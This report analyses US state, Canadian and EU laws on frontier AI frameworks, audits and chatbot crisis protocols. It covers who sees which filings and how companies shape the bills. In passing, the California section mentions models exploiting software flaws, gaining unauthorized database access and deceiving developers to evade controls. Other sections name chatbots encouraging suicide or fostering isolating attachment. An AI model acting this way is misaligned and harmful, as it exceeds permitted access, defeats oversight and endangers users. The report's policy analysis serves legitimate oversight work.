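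The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require developers to hire an auditor. MultiState likewise reports that negotiators dropped the audits. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and report how far outside evaluators took part, but neither duty sets a minimum level of outside involvement. Both the amendment and the codified law give January 1, 2027 as the start date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* conflicts with the law's text by listing audits among the developer's obligations and giving July 1, 2027 as the date when the law becomes fully effective.

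### What the Illinois auditor must check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must check compliance with the act's section on frameworks. That section requires the company to follow its framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its promises. The audit also covers the section's other duties, such as publishing reports on new models and sending summaries of internal-use risk to the state.

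The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied. It must describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements where they would help. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has made senior people responsible and given them enough power. The auditor describes the methods and information behind the findings, discloses any conflicts of interest and signs the report.

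To do this, the auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or copies. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year, so Coglianese and Lazer's worry about lenient auditors still applies.

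Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the report, but the statute gives them the redacted version. Even if officials ask for access to the report, the company may make the permitted redactions. The public and the state may therefore learn that a company deviated from its framework, but not exactly how.

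In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this audit is a compliance review, not an adequacy review. An auditor can report that a company gave testers two weeks instead of the four it promised, but has no duty to judge whether four weeks would have been enough.

### The dispute over audit standards

Industry groups opposed the audit requirement while the bill was before the legislature and the governor. Under the requirement, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," a phrase that comes from financial auditing. In a letter requesting a veto, the trade association NetChoice (2026) argued that no such standards exist for frontier AI because no standards body, regulator or industry group has written them. It said developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. The technology trade group CTA made a similar argument in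 a letter to a state senator. It added that there were too few qualified auditors and that Illinois should wait to see how the laws in California and New York worked. Another trade group, CCIA (2026), also requested a veto, citing practical problems with the audits.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection weak. It argues that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop standards and that a legal requirement will give people a reason to do so. It also points out that the audit is fairly modest, because it tests a company against its own framework and doesn't require agreement on which safety benchmarks are good, which is contested.

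I think the reply works for much of the audit but not all of it. To check whether a company gave testers the four weeks it promised, an auditor needs the testers' contract, their access logs and the release date. Auditors in other industries routinely do this kind of work. Assessing whether a senior safety official at an AI company has enough power is harder, because two competent auditors could disagree. NetChoice's warning about penalties is also somewhat overstated. The penalty for a first violation is capped at $1 million. Under the penalty section, a company can be punished for failing to have an audit, not for receiving an unfavorable one, though the auditor might uncover a breach that the attorney general could pursue.

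Vague frameworks are easy to comply with, and better auditing standards would not change that. The NYU center argues that the audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks, but SB 315 does not require them to.

### Open questions in carrying out the laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. How well the laws work will depend partly on decisions officials have yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, identifies several of these decisions in California: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services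 and another has joined Anthropic.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, which raises the question of which developers the laws should cover. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would have to pass any change.

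The Carnegie report describes SB 53's approach to frameworks as a "trust but verify" system in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies can check their claims. But the state has limited means of checking. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 does not provide for an auditor to compare them with a company's records. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

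The report also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Many such events probably fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model broke into a database and copied its contents without injuring anyone, the developer would usually have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company to evade its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Officials may therefore hear little about near misses that could help them prevent worse incidents.

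Another concern is that AI could fully automate AI research and make capabilities grow very quickly. Much of this growth would happen inside a company before it released anything. SB 53 covers risks from internal use, but a summary sent every three months could reach the state long after the situation had changed.

### How far these laws reach ordinary chatbot harms

The three laws do very little about suicide, self-harm or the sexual exploitation of minors by chatbots. Under all three, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft; or evading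 the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot encouraged one teenager to commit suicide, that one death would fall far short of the required number of deaths. If 60 teenagers died this way over a year, a court would probably treat their deaths as 60 separate incidents. The chatbot's replies would also be hard to fit into any of the three kinds of conduct. A developer could therefore leave suicide out of its framework and still comply.

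The definition of a critical safety incident leaves slightly more room to cover chatbot harms, because loss of control of a model counts even if it injures only one person. An attorney general could try to argue that a chatbot was out of control if it acted against its safety training. The statutes don't define loss of control, but a bad answer in an ordinary conversation doesn't seem to fit the term.

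The false-statement rule is just as narrow. It would not cover a developer that exaggerated how well its chatbot handled suicidal users, so any liability would have to come from another law. A state might be able to enforce a promise about suicide if the developer put it in its frontier AI framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its crisis protocol in a separate document. The most useful disclosure for a parent may be the transparency report's list of intended uses and general restrictions, which might include a minimum age.

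A separate Illinois bill, HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed addressing both kinds of risk in a single law. It would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. SB 315 instead follows California in leaving child protection to other laws.

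## State laws on safety policies for chatbots

State legislators broadly agree that a chatbot provider should have a crisis protocol, but they disagree about what else it should write down and who should be able to read it. Utah offers legal protection to companies that file a policy and follow it. California makes companies publish their crisis protocols, and in 2027 it will also require a child safety policy and independent audits. Colorado will require yearly reports, and its attorney general wants them to include many figures.

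### Utah: a filed policy as a legal defense

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452), which took effect on May 7, 2025, covers mental health chatbots. A chatbot falls into this category if it holds conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist, and if the company presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law exempts chatbots that offer only scripted exercises or only match users with human therapists, as well as general companion apps that don't appear to offer treatment.

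No company has to file a policy under HB 452. A company that does can use the policy as an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if a violation occurred. To succeed, the company must prove that it:

- created, maintained and carried out a policy with the required contents
- kept records on the chatbot's underlying models, training data, privacy compliance, handling of user data and continuing safety work
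- filed the policy with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and paid the fee
- complied with every requirement of the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation

The policy must state what the chatbot is for, what it can do and where its limits are. It must also describe the procedures by which the company:

1. involves licensed therapists in development and review
2. develops and monitors the chatbot in line with clinical best practices
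3. tests it before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that its output is no riskier for a user than therapy with a licensed therapist
4. identifies foreseeable harms and harmful interactions
5. lets users report harmful interactions
6. assesses and responds to risks to users or other people
7. details what it has done to prevent or reduce the harms it identified
8. responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
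9. makes sure that someone impartial, on its own staff or from outside, regularly checks how safe, accurate and effective the chatbot is
10. gives users any instructions they need for safe use
11. makes sure users understand that they are talking to AI
12. makes sure users understand the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits
13. puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit
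14. prevents discriminatory treatment of users
15. complies with federal health privacy rules and consumer protection law

This list is much longer than California's for crisis protocols, and its third item comes close to setting a minimum safety standard. But to show that its chatbot is no riskier than therapy, a company would need to know how often therapy harms patients, and HB 452 doesn't specify how to measure the risk of either.

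Because the company must prove the affirmative defense, it has a reason to test and to keep records. In an ordinary case, the state has to show that the company broke a rule, so missing records can help the company. Under this bill, a company that cannot produce its test results will struggle to prove that it tested. The bill's opening summary mentions "rebuttable presumptions," which would have been more favorable to companies, but the operative text contains only the affirmative defense.

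The last condition again gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that misses one of its promised weekly safety reviews could lose the whole defense. The fifteen required topics keep a company from leaving a subject out, but it can still promise very little on each.

The defense a company gets by filing is also narrow. It applies only to actions under Utah's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, such as a claim that a chatbot practiced therapy without a license. It does not cover HB 452's own bans on selling users' health information or hiding advertisements, which carry fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It would not defeat a family's lawsuit over a death either. A company therefore gains little by filing if it doubts Utah will accuse it of unlicensed therapy.

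HB 452 doesn't require the division to publish the policies or report how many companies have filed one. It also doesn't make the policies confidential, so an outsider would probably have to request a copy from the division under the state's public records law. That copy might be out of date, because companies may file revisions but don't have to. A company that changes its practice without refiling takes a risk, since a court would compare its conduct with the version on file.

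In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, including Utah's. They group these laws together because each restricts chatbots that pose as mental health professionals.

### California's SB 243: a published protocol and a yearly count

California's SB 243 prohibits providers from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*, a Senate floor analysis. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line.

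The first annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention are due in July 2027. Until then, the public can read what companies say they do but has no official figures on how often they do it. The referral counts in those reports will lack context, because providers don't have to report how many conversations they handled or how many referrals were mistaken.

### California's SB 1119: assessments, a child safety policy and audits

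Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It covers the same companion chatbots as SB 243 and replaces that law's few rules for minors with a much longer set. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its new duties start on July 1, 2027, according to *Adam's Law*, an analysis from the law firm ZwillGen (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

A provider must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. In an app, it can mostly rely on an age signal that California law requires operating systems and app stores to pass on. In a web browser, where there may be no signal, it must use another method. The attorney general's proposed regulations would accept an age estimated from a face scan, for example, but not one the user simply states.

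A provider that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must consider physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination, and outline what it has done to reduce those risks. It must also publish a child safety policy that explains how the chatbot's design prevents these harms and how the provider complies with the rest of the law. As Eichen and Leong describe these duties, the provider does not have to publish the assessment, so parents may learn about the safeguards without learning how serious the provider thought the risks were.

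In addition to the crisis protocol, the law requires a provider to act if it determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The provider must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. A provider with a good written protocol could still break this rule by failing to take either step.

A provider that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of these requirements. It only has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Some companies will probably find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to pay for assessments and audits. That could protect teenagers from a bad chatbot or push them toward a provider that ignores the law.

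SB 1119 brought back the independent audits that SB 243 had lost, but legislators kept changing who would see the results:

- In the version of April 28, 2026, companies would have submitted their audits to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) warned that this report would bring major yearly costs.
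- In a version that CalMatters summarized, the attorney general could obtain an audit report only by asking for it, and only for cause. The report would then be confidential.
- In a version that the California Legislature analyzed, companies would have sent every report to the attorney general, starting within 180 days of new regulations. These reports would also have been confidential.

The signed law still requires audits. Parents could not have read the reports under either version that made them confidential, so they may not be able to see an audit in 2027. The choice between those two versions affects enforcement, because an attorney general who receives every report, rather than needing cause to request one, can notice problems without a complaint or prior suspicion.

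In the version CalMatters summarized, the auditor had to report whether the company had established policies and practices to comply with the law and whether it had followed them. The lead auditor had to certify the results under penalty of perjury. This audit resembles the compliance review in Illinois SB 315, but it would measure the company against duties the legislature wrote, so a vague policy would be less likely to help the company pass.

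### Colorado: a report the state can question

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's HB 26-1263 on May 29, 2026, and its requirements apply from January 1, 2027. The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) defines the covered services as publicly accessible AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation. Unlike California's law, Colorado's also covers chatbots that don't sustain a relationship with the user. It requires providers to estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and maintain a crisis protocol.

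Each provider must also report to the attorney general every year, starting July 1, 2027. The reports cover crisis referrals and protocols, as in California, but also "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of the safeguards. The attorney general decides what those metrics are. The law does not require him to write rules, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that he chose to, partly to settle what the reports should contain.

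The result was the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed on August 11. Under this draft, a provider would report:

- its size, in one of five bands from under 500,000 monthly users to more than 10 million
- the number of crisis referrals and the total number of conversations in the same period
- the share of referrals that responded to a real sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm
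- its protocols, in enough detail for officials to evaluate them
- how it tests the protocols, how it finds cases they missed, and the values of its metrics over time
- the ages of its users, how it estimates them, and how many adults and minors it first put in the wrong group
- how often minors encountered sexual content, according to outside reports and its own monitoring

The draft suggests details that a description of a crisis protocol could include, such as the threshold for human review of a conversation, when the company calls emergency services, and how the system distinguishes a real risk from a figure of speech. California's providers can leave all of these out of what they post.

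To see how the extra figures would help, suppose that two companies each have an app where one in every 1,000 conversations involves a real risk of suicide.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Conversations | 20 million | 2 million |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 90% | 30% |
| Correct referrals | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Conversations with a real risk | 20,000 | 2,000 |
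| Share of real risks caught | 18% | 60% |

In California, both companies would report 4,000 referrals. Colorado reports would also include the next two rows. Company B catches more than three times as large a share of the users at risk, though Company A might look better because it raises few false alarms. A needless hotline number does much less harm than a missed crisis. The last row matters most, and a company can estimate it only by checking conversations that its detector did not flag. The draft asks companies how they measure missed cases and what values they got, but it lets them choose the metrics, which makes the question easier to evade than a required miss rate would be.

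The draft also defines an "evidence-based method" for measuring suicidal thoughts, a term California left undefined. It requires that researchers have tested the method, including how many real cases it detects and how many false alarms it raises. The examples are clinical tools such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. These tools rely on asking a patient questions, so a company that wants to use one on chat logs would have to show that it also works on them.

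Officials could ask a provider for records or a demonstration to verify anything in its report, and the provider would have 30 days to comply. This is the draft's main advantage over a posted protocol like those in California, where readers cannot demand the data behind a figure they doubt.

The public should see at least part of the reports. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a final estimate of the law's costs, says the Department of Law must publish them on its website and plans to do so after reviewing them. The law protects trade secrets, so companies will probably ask the department to withhold some details. The estimate includes no extra money or staff for this work because it projects only a small workload. Existing staff may be able to post the documents, but checking the detection rates of dozens of chatbots would take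 people with technical skills.

Representative Richardson's *House Floor Amendment* in the Colorado General Assembly would have required providers to keep, for at least two years, records of interactions flagged as violations and to give them to the attorney general on request. The amendment failed on April 20. Without a duty to keep conversations, a provider may delete the evidence before officials ask for it.

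The draft has a mistake in its timetable. The first report is due by July 1, 2027, "covering calendar year 2027," when half of that year will remain. The second, due a year later, covers the preceding calendar year, so it also covers 2027. If the department instead asked for 2026 in the first report, companies would be describing a year before the law applied to them.

The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, so the final rules may differ from the August version. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least twelve months after final publication to comply. The department had kept the January start date and offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected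 that this assurance would not bind the attorney general. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups also complained about the tight schedule and conflicts with existing laws. Much of the argument concerns a separate law on automated decisions that the same rules cover. For chatbots, lenient enforcement will probably mean that some of the first reports lack detail.

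Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reported that parents in the group Blue Rising want a stronger law in 2027. They object to phrases such as "technically feasible measures" and "reasonable measures," which they think leave too much to the industry. The August draft partly addresses their objections. Officials judging whether a company took every feasible measure would consider whether it had tested its safeguards on realistic conversations with minors and documented the tests. They would also consider alternatives, including not offering the chatbot at all.

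### Documents owed in other states

Tobey and colleagues compared twelve state laws on companion chatbots, including those of California (SB 243) and Colorado. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and some require companies to post the protocol. The table lists the other ten states.

| State and bill | Start | Document owed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S 3008C | November 5, 2025 | Crisis protocol |
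| Hawaii, SB 3001 | Already in force | Crisis protocol, with evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Crisis protocol, with further steps based on clinical best practices for users who remain at risk |
| Georgia, SB 540 | 2027 | Crisis protocol, with further steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Crisis protocol |
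| Connecticut, SB 5 | 2027 | Crisis protocol |
| Idaho, SB 1297 | 2027 | Crisis protocol |
| Iowa, SF 2417 | 2027 | Crisis protocol |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | 2027 | Crisis protocol |
| Rhode Island, SB 2195 | 2027 | Crisis protocol |

Several states extend the protocols to severe emotional crises, violence against others or eating disorders. A company that operates nationally could write one protocol that meets the broadest of these requirements, or write a core text and add to it state by state.

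Connecticut relies least on documents. Its law bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is close to the standard in AB 1064, which California's governor vetoed because he feared it would amount to a ban. Connecticut's experience could show whether he was right. Companies may withdraw their chatbots from minors in the state, which would make the standard a ban in practice, or they may redesign the chatbots, which a disclosure law can only encourage.

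New York's legislature had passed a second chatbot bill, S 9051, by late August 2026, when Gluck and Fryc listed it as awaiting signature. By November, they counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from 98 in 34 states that summer.

### Bills on child protection plans and in Congress

Illinois SB 3261 would go further than most of the laws in the table by requiring large chatbot providers to publish a child protection plan and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments. This would bring chatbot laws closer to the frontier AI laws, which require large developers to report both their plans and their results. Parents could compare a provider's plan with its test findings and see whether the findings got worse from one model to the next.

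SB 3261 appears to have stalled. Gluck and Fryc's August list includes chatbot bills that passed at least one chamber, and SB 3261 is not on it. Utah's HB 286 is also missing, but this is weaker evidence that it stalled, because the list leaves out broader AI bills that affect chatbots only indirectly. Neither bill was among the sixteen chatbot laws that the list recorded as enacted.

By late August, the House had passed the KIDS Act (HR 7757). Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) had each passed a Senate committee. Bills that have not passed both houses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A federal law could add to the states' requirements or override them.

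### Companies' part in drafting the bills

Technology companies have helped write some of the laws that will apply to them. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation, reported that companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption matters more than any detail of what a policy must contain, because the company then does not need a policy for that product. Stand-alone voice assistants, for example, fall outside both of California's companion chatbot laws, even if children confide in them.

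Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar chatbot bills in several states and examined when their rules for children would apply. Hawaii's would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's would apply only if the user had an account. Some safety advocates called this a "technical loophole," since a company with strong signs that a user was 14 could still avoid the duties if the user had no account. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to these provisions for different reasons.

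Not every state adopted the narrow wording. The governor vetoed the only Arizona bill on Gluck and Fryc's list. In most of the laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, the rules for minors apply if the company knows or has reason to know a user's age, which makes it harder for companies to ignore obvious signs. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of access to sexual content justifies it.

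Shared wording is weak evidence of who wrote a bill, because legislators can copy a definition from a lenient draft and attach much tougher duties to it. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all cover chatbots that simulate "human conversation and interaction," which suggests a common template, but Connecticut's law is among the strictest in the country.

Companies sometimes take part openly in lawmaking. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said he and his colleagues had consulted technology companies to produce a bill the companies could reasonably carry out, according to KUNC's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). In California, OpenAI joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety advocates and others criticized the measure and the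 decision to bypass the legislature, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The two organizations paused the effort, and legislators pursued SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill.

Consulting companies can help legislators avoid rules that nobody can follow, because companies know what their detection systems can do. But companies also know which definitions would exclude their products and which figures would embarrass them. Legislators who accept a company's draft should at least ask which of its products the draft would cover.

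### One companion app in three states

Wren is a hypothetical companion app for people aged 13 and over. The small company that runs it uses another company's model and has 600,000 monthly users, some in Utah, California and Colorado. Wren's app store page says it can help users manage anxiety, so Utah could treat it as a mental health chatbot. The table assumes that Colorado adopts its August draft.

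| State | Document | Where it goes | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental health policy (optional) | Division of Professional Licensing | Before any conduct the company may have to defend | The division; others probably only on request |
| Utah | Records on development and safety (optional) | Company's files | Same | The company, until it has to prove its defense |
| California | Details of crisis protocol | Company's website | Since January 1, 2026 | Anyone |
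| California | Annual report on crisis referrals and protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention | From July 1, 2027 | The office; the public sees the data it posts |
| California | Risk assessment for children | Company's files | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, from July 1, 2027 | The company and probably its auditor |
| California | Child safety policy | Published | From July 1, 2027 | Anyone |
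| California | Independent audit report | Attorney general, yearly or on request, depending on the version | Within 180 days of new regulations, in one version | Confidential in both later versions |
| Colorado | Annual report with protocols and metrics | Attorney general | From July 1, 2027 | Anyone, after the department reviews and publishes it |

Three of these deadlines fall on July 1, 2027, but the company can reuse some of the work. Under Colorado's draft, it can submit a report written for another state if the report is reasonably similar and has an appendix with the missing information. Wren's maker could send Colorado its California report with an appendix giving the number of conversations, the accuracy of its referrals and the figures on minors. Once Colorado publishes that appendix, parents in California can read it too.

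The company that supplies the model may also have to file a report with Colorado. Under the August draft, a firm counts as making a chatbot service publicly available if it develops the service and offers it to a third party through a license. If that wording applies to Wren's supplier, both companies would have to explain their safeguards, which could reveal whether each is relying on the other to detect a crisis.

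Suppose that in the autumn of 2027 a 15-year-old tells Wren that he plans to kill himself, in slang the detector doesn't recognize, so Wren shows no hotline number. The referral count in California and the posted protocol stay the same. An auditor might discover the weakness by testing the detector with teenagers' slang, but the boy's parents would probably not see the audit report.

Colorado's referral figures would not change either. The company could report this conversation only if it checked a sample of those its detector had not flagged and found this one. If officials suspected a problem, they could ask for the results of such checks, and a company that had never done any would have to say so.

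In Utah, the outcome could depend on a few words in the filed policy. If the company had promised to respond in real time to every acute risk of physical harm, it would have broken its policy and could not use the defense in a licensing case. But it could argue that it had followed the policy if it had promised to respond whenever its system detected such a risk.

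## Safety plans and filings required outside the United States

In Utah, a company could lose its legal defense over a few words in its policy. Under a bill before Canada's Parliament, a chatbot provider's compliance would depend mainly on what its product does, and its written plan would count as evidence. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and China also rely on regulators who see more information than the public does.

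### Which chatbots Canada's Bill C-34 would cover

Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and set duties for social media services and chatbots. The bill covers a chatbot if people in Canada can reach it online, its replies are humanlike and not fully scripted, and someone could use it to simulate a lasting relationship such as friendship, romance or therapy. Because the test is what the chatbot can do, a general assistant like ChatGPT would probably qualify even if few people treat it as a companion. The cabinet would set the number of users above which the duties apply, and could add smaller services that pose a significant risk.

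A provider must take adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content and against harmful behavior by its chatbot, such as posing as a licensed professional, encouraging suicide or manipulating users into an attachment that may cut them off from other people. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a human being.

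### What goes into the digital safety plan

The provider must submit a digital safety plan to the Commission for each chatbot and post it on the service. The plan must include:

- the provider's assessment of the risks of harmful content and behavior
- its measures against them, how effective it thinks they are, and the indicators it uses to judge
- the design features that protect children
- the staff and other resources it devotes to compliance
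- how many problems users flagged, and what the provider did about them
- its criteria for telling the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, and how often it did so
- the topics and main findings of any research it has done on harm from the chatbot
- an inventory of the data behind most of this information

The plan is largely a report on a past period, despite its name. It combines a safety policy with a risk assessment. It also covers how well a company's measures worked, which most state chatbot laws do not require.

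The public version can be much less detailed. A provider may leave out the inventory, trade secrets, and any financial, commercial, scientific or technical information that it consistently keeps confidential. It must leave out the circumstances of its reports to the police. The share of suicidal users that a detector misses is technical information, so a company that has never released the figure could argue that it is confidential. Parents would then learn that the company has a detector and how it evaluates it, but not the results of the evaluation.

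The duty to summarize research could discourage companies from looking for problems, an incentive that Coglianese and Lazer described. A company that never studies whether its chatbot makes teenagers lonelier has no findings on that to report.

Outside researchers could get some of the underlying data. The Commission may accredit research and education organizations, let them see the inventories, and order a provider to give them access to data listed there. But the inventories exclude the content of conversations, so researchers could not read chats and count missed crises this way. The inventories also do not have to list data that a company used only for its own research on harm.

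### Penalties without a duty to keep the plan's promises

Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law by departing from its own framework, but Bill C-34 has no such rule. A company that promised weekly safety reviews and held them monthly would violate the Canadian act only if its measures were inadequate, it broke some other duty or it misled the Commission. Vague wording would therefore protect a company less than it does in California, and a precise promise would carry less risk.

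The word "adequate" is the weak point, because the bill lists no factors for judging whether a chatbot's measures meet that standard. For social media, the Commission must consider how well the measures work, the size of the service and what the company can afford.

The maximum penalty is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. For a company with C$10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be C$300 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of C$3 million. Misleading the Commission or defying its orders can bring fines of up to 5% of revenue or C$20 million. A company that proves due diligence can escape liability, which gives it the same reason to keep test records as Utah's defense does.

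### The bill's progress and what it leaves for later

The government introduced the bill on June 10, 2026. Culture minister Marc Miller told reporters on December 1 that he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). By December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The government has a majority, so it will largely decide which changes succeed. The bill must still pass the House and the Senate, and the cabinet would then choose when each part takes effect.

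The main complaint is that the bill postpones too many decisions. In testimony reproduced in his *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), law professor Michael Geist counted 50 key decisions left to be made, 19 by the cabinet and 31 by a Commission that does not exist yet. For chatbots, these include which services the law covers, when plans are due, what period they describe and what extra safeguards companies must adopt. The Government of Canada responds in *Bill C-34 the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) that regulations will let the Commission adjust the rules as risks and technology change.

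Delay is a more practical worry. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that, during the House debate, a Conservative MP cited a government estimate that setting up the regulator and issuing rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. If the bill passed in the spring of 2027, the first plans might not appear until well into 2028.

Geist's strongest objections concern the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which does not apply to chatbots. The bill is quite specific about what a chatbot plan must contain, but it sets no standard for judging the answers. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary asked the committee to require plans to address "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards," MediaPolicy.ca reported. Much of that list suits a social media feed, and a version for chatbots might cover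 long conversations, missed crises and emotional dependence.

The advocacy group OpenMedia wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and free expression (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). A provider could reduce its measured suicide risk by ending every conversation about sadness, and a plan that reported only that risk would make this look like progress. Under the bill, social media companies need not unreasonably restrict expression to reduce harmful content, but the matching duty for chatbots does not state this limit.

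### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU already receives documents of this kind, though they concern models more than chatbots. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from what those models can do. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 as one way to show compliance.

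A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, much like a frontier AI framework, and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. Before releasing a model, it also sends the office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. The report includes random samples of test inputs and outputs, so officials can judge whether the company graded its model leniently.

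The framework must also identify who inside the company handles risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company that assigns them clearly will find it harder to claim that no one was responsible for a missed test.

The Code emphasizes filing over publication. It calls for public summaries of frameworks and Model Reports only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. In California, by contrast, developers publish the framework and file much less.

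OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed. A separate code on labeling AI-generated content, unrelated to safety frameworks, has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

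Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice," so much of the enforcement may happen in meetings out of public view.

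Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

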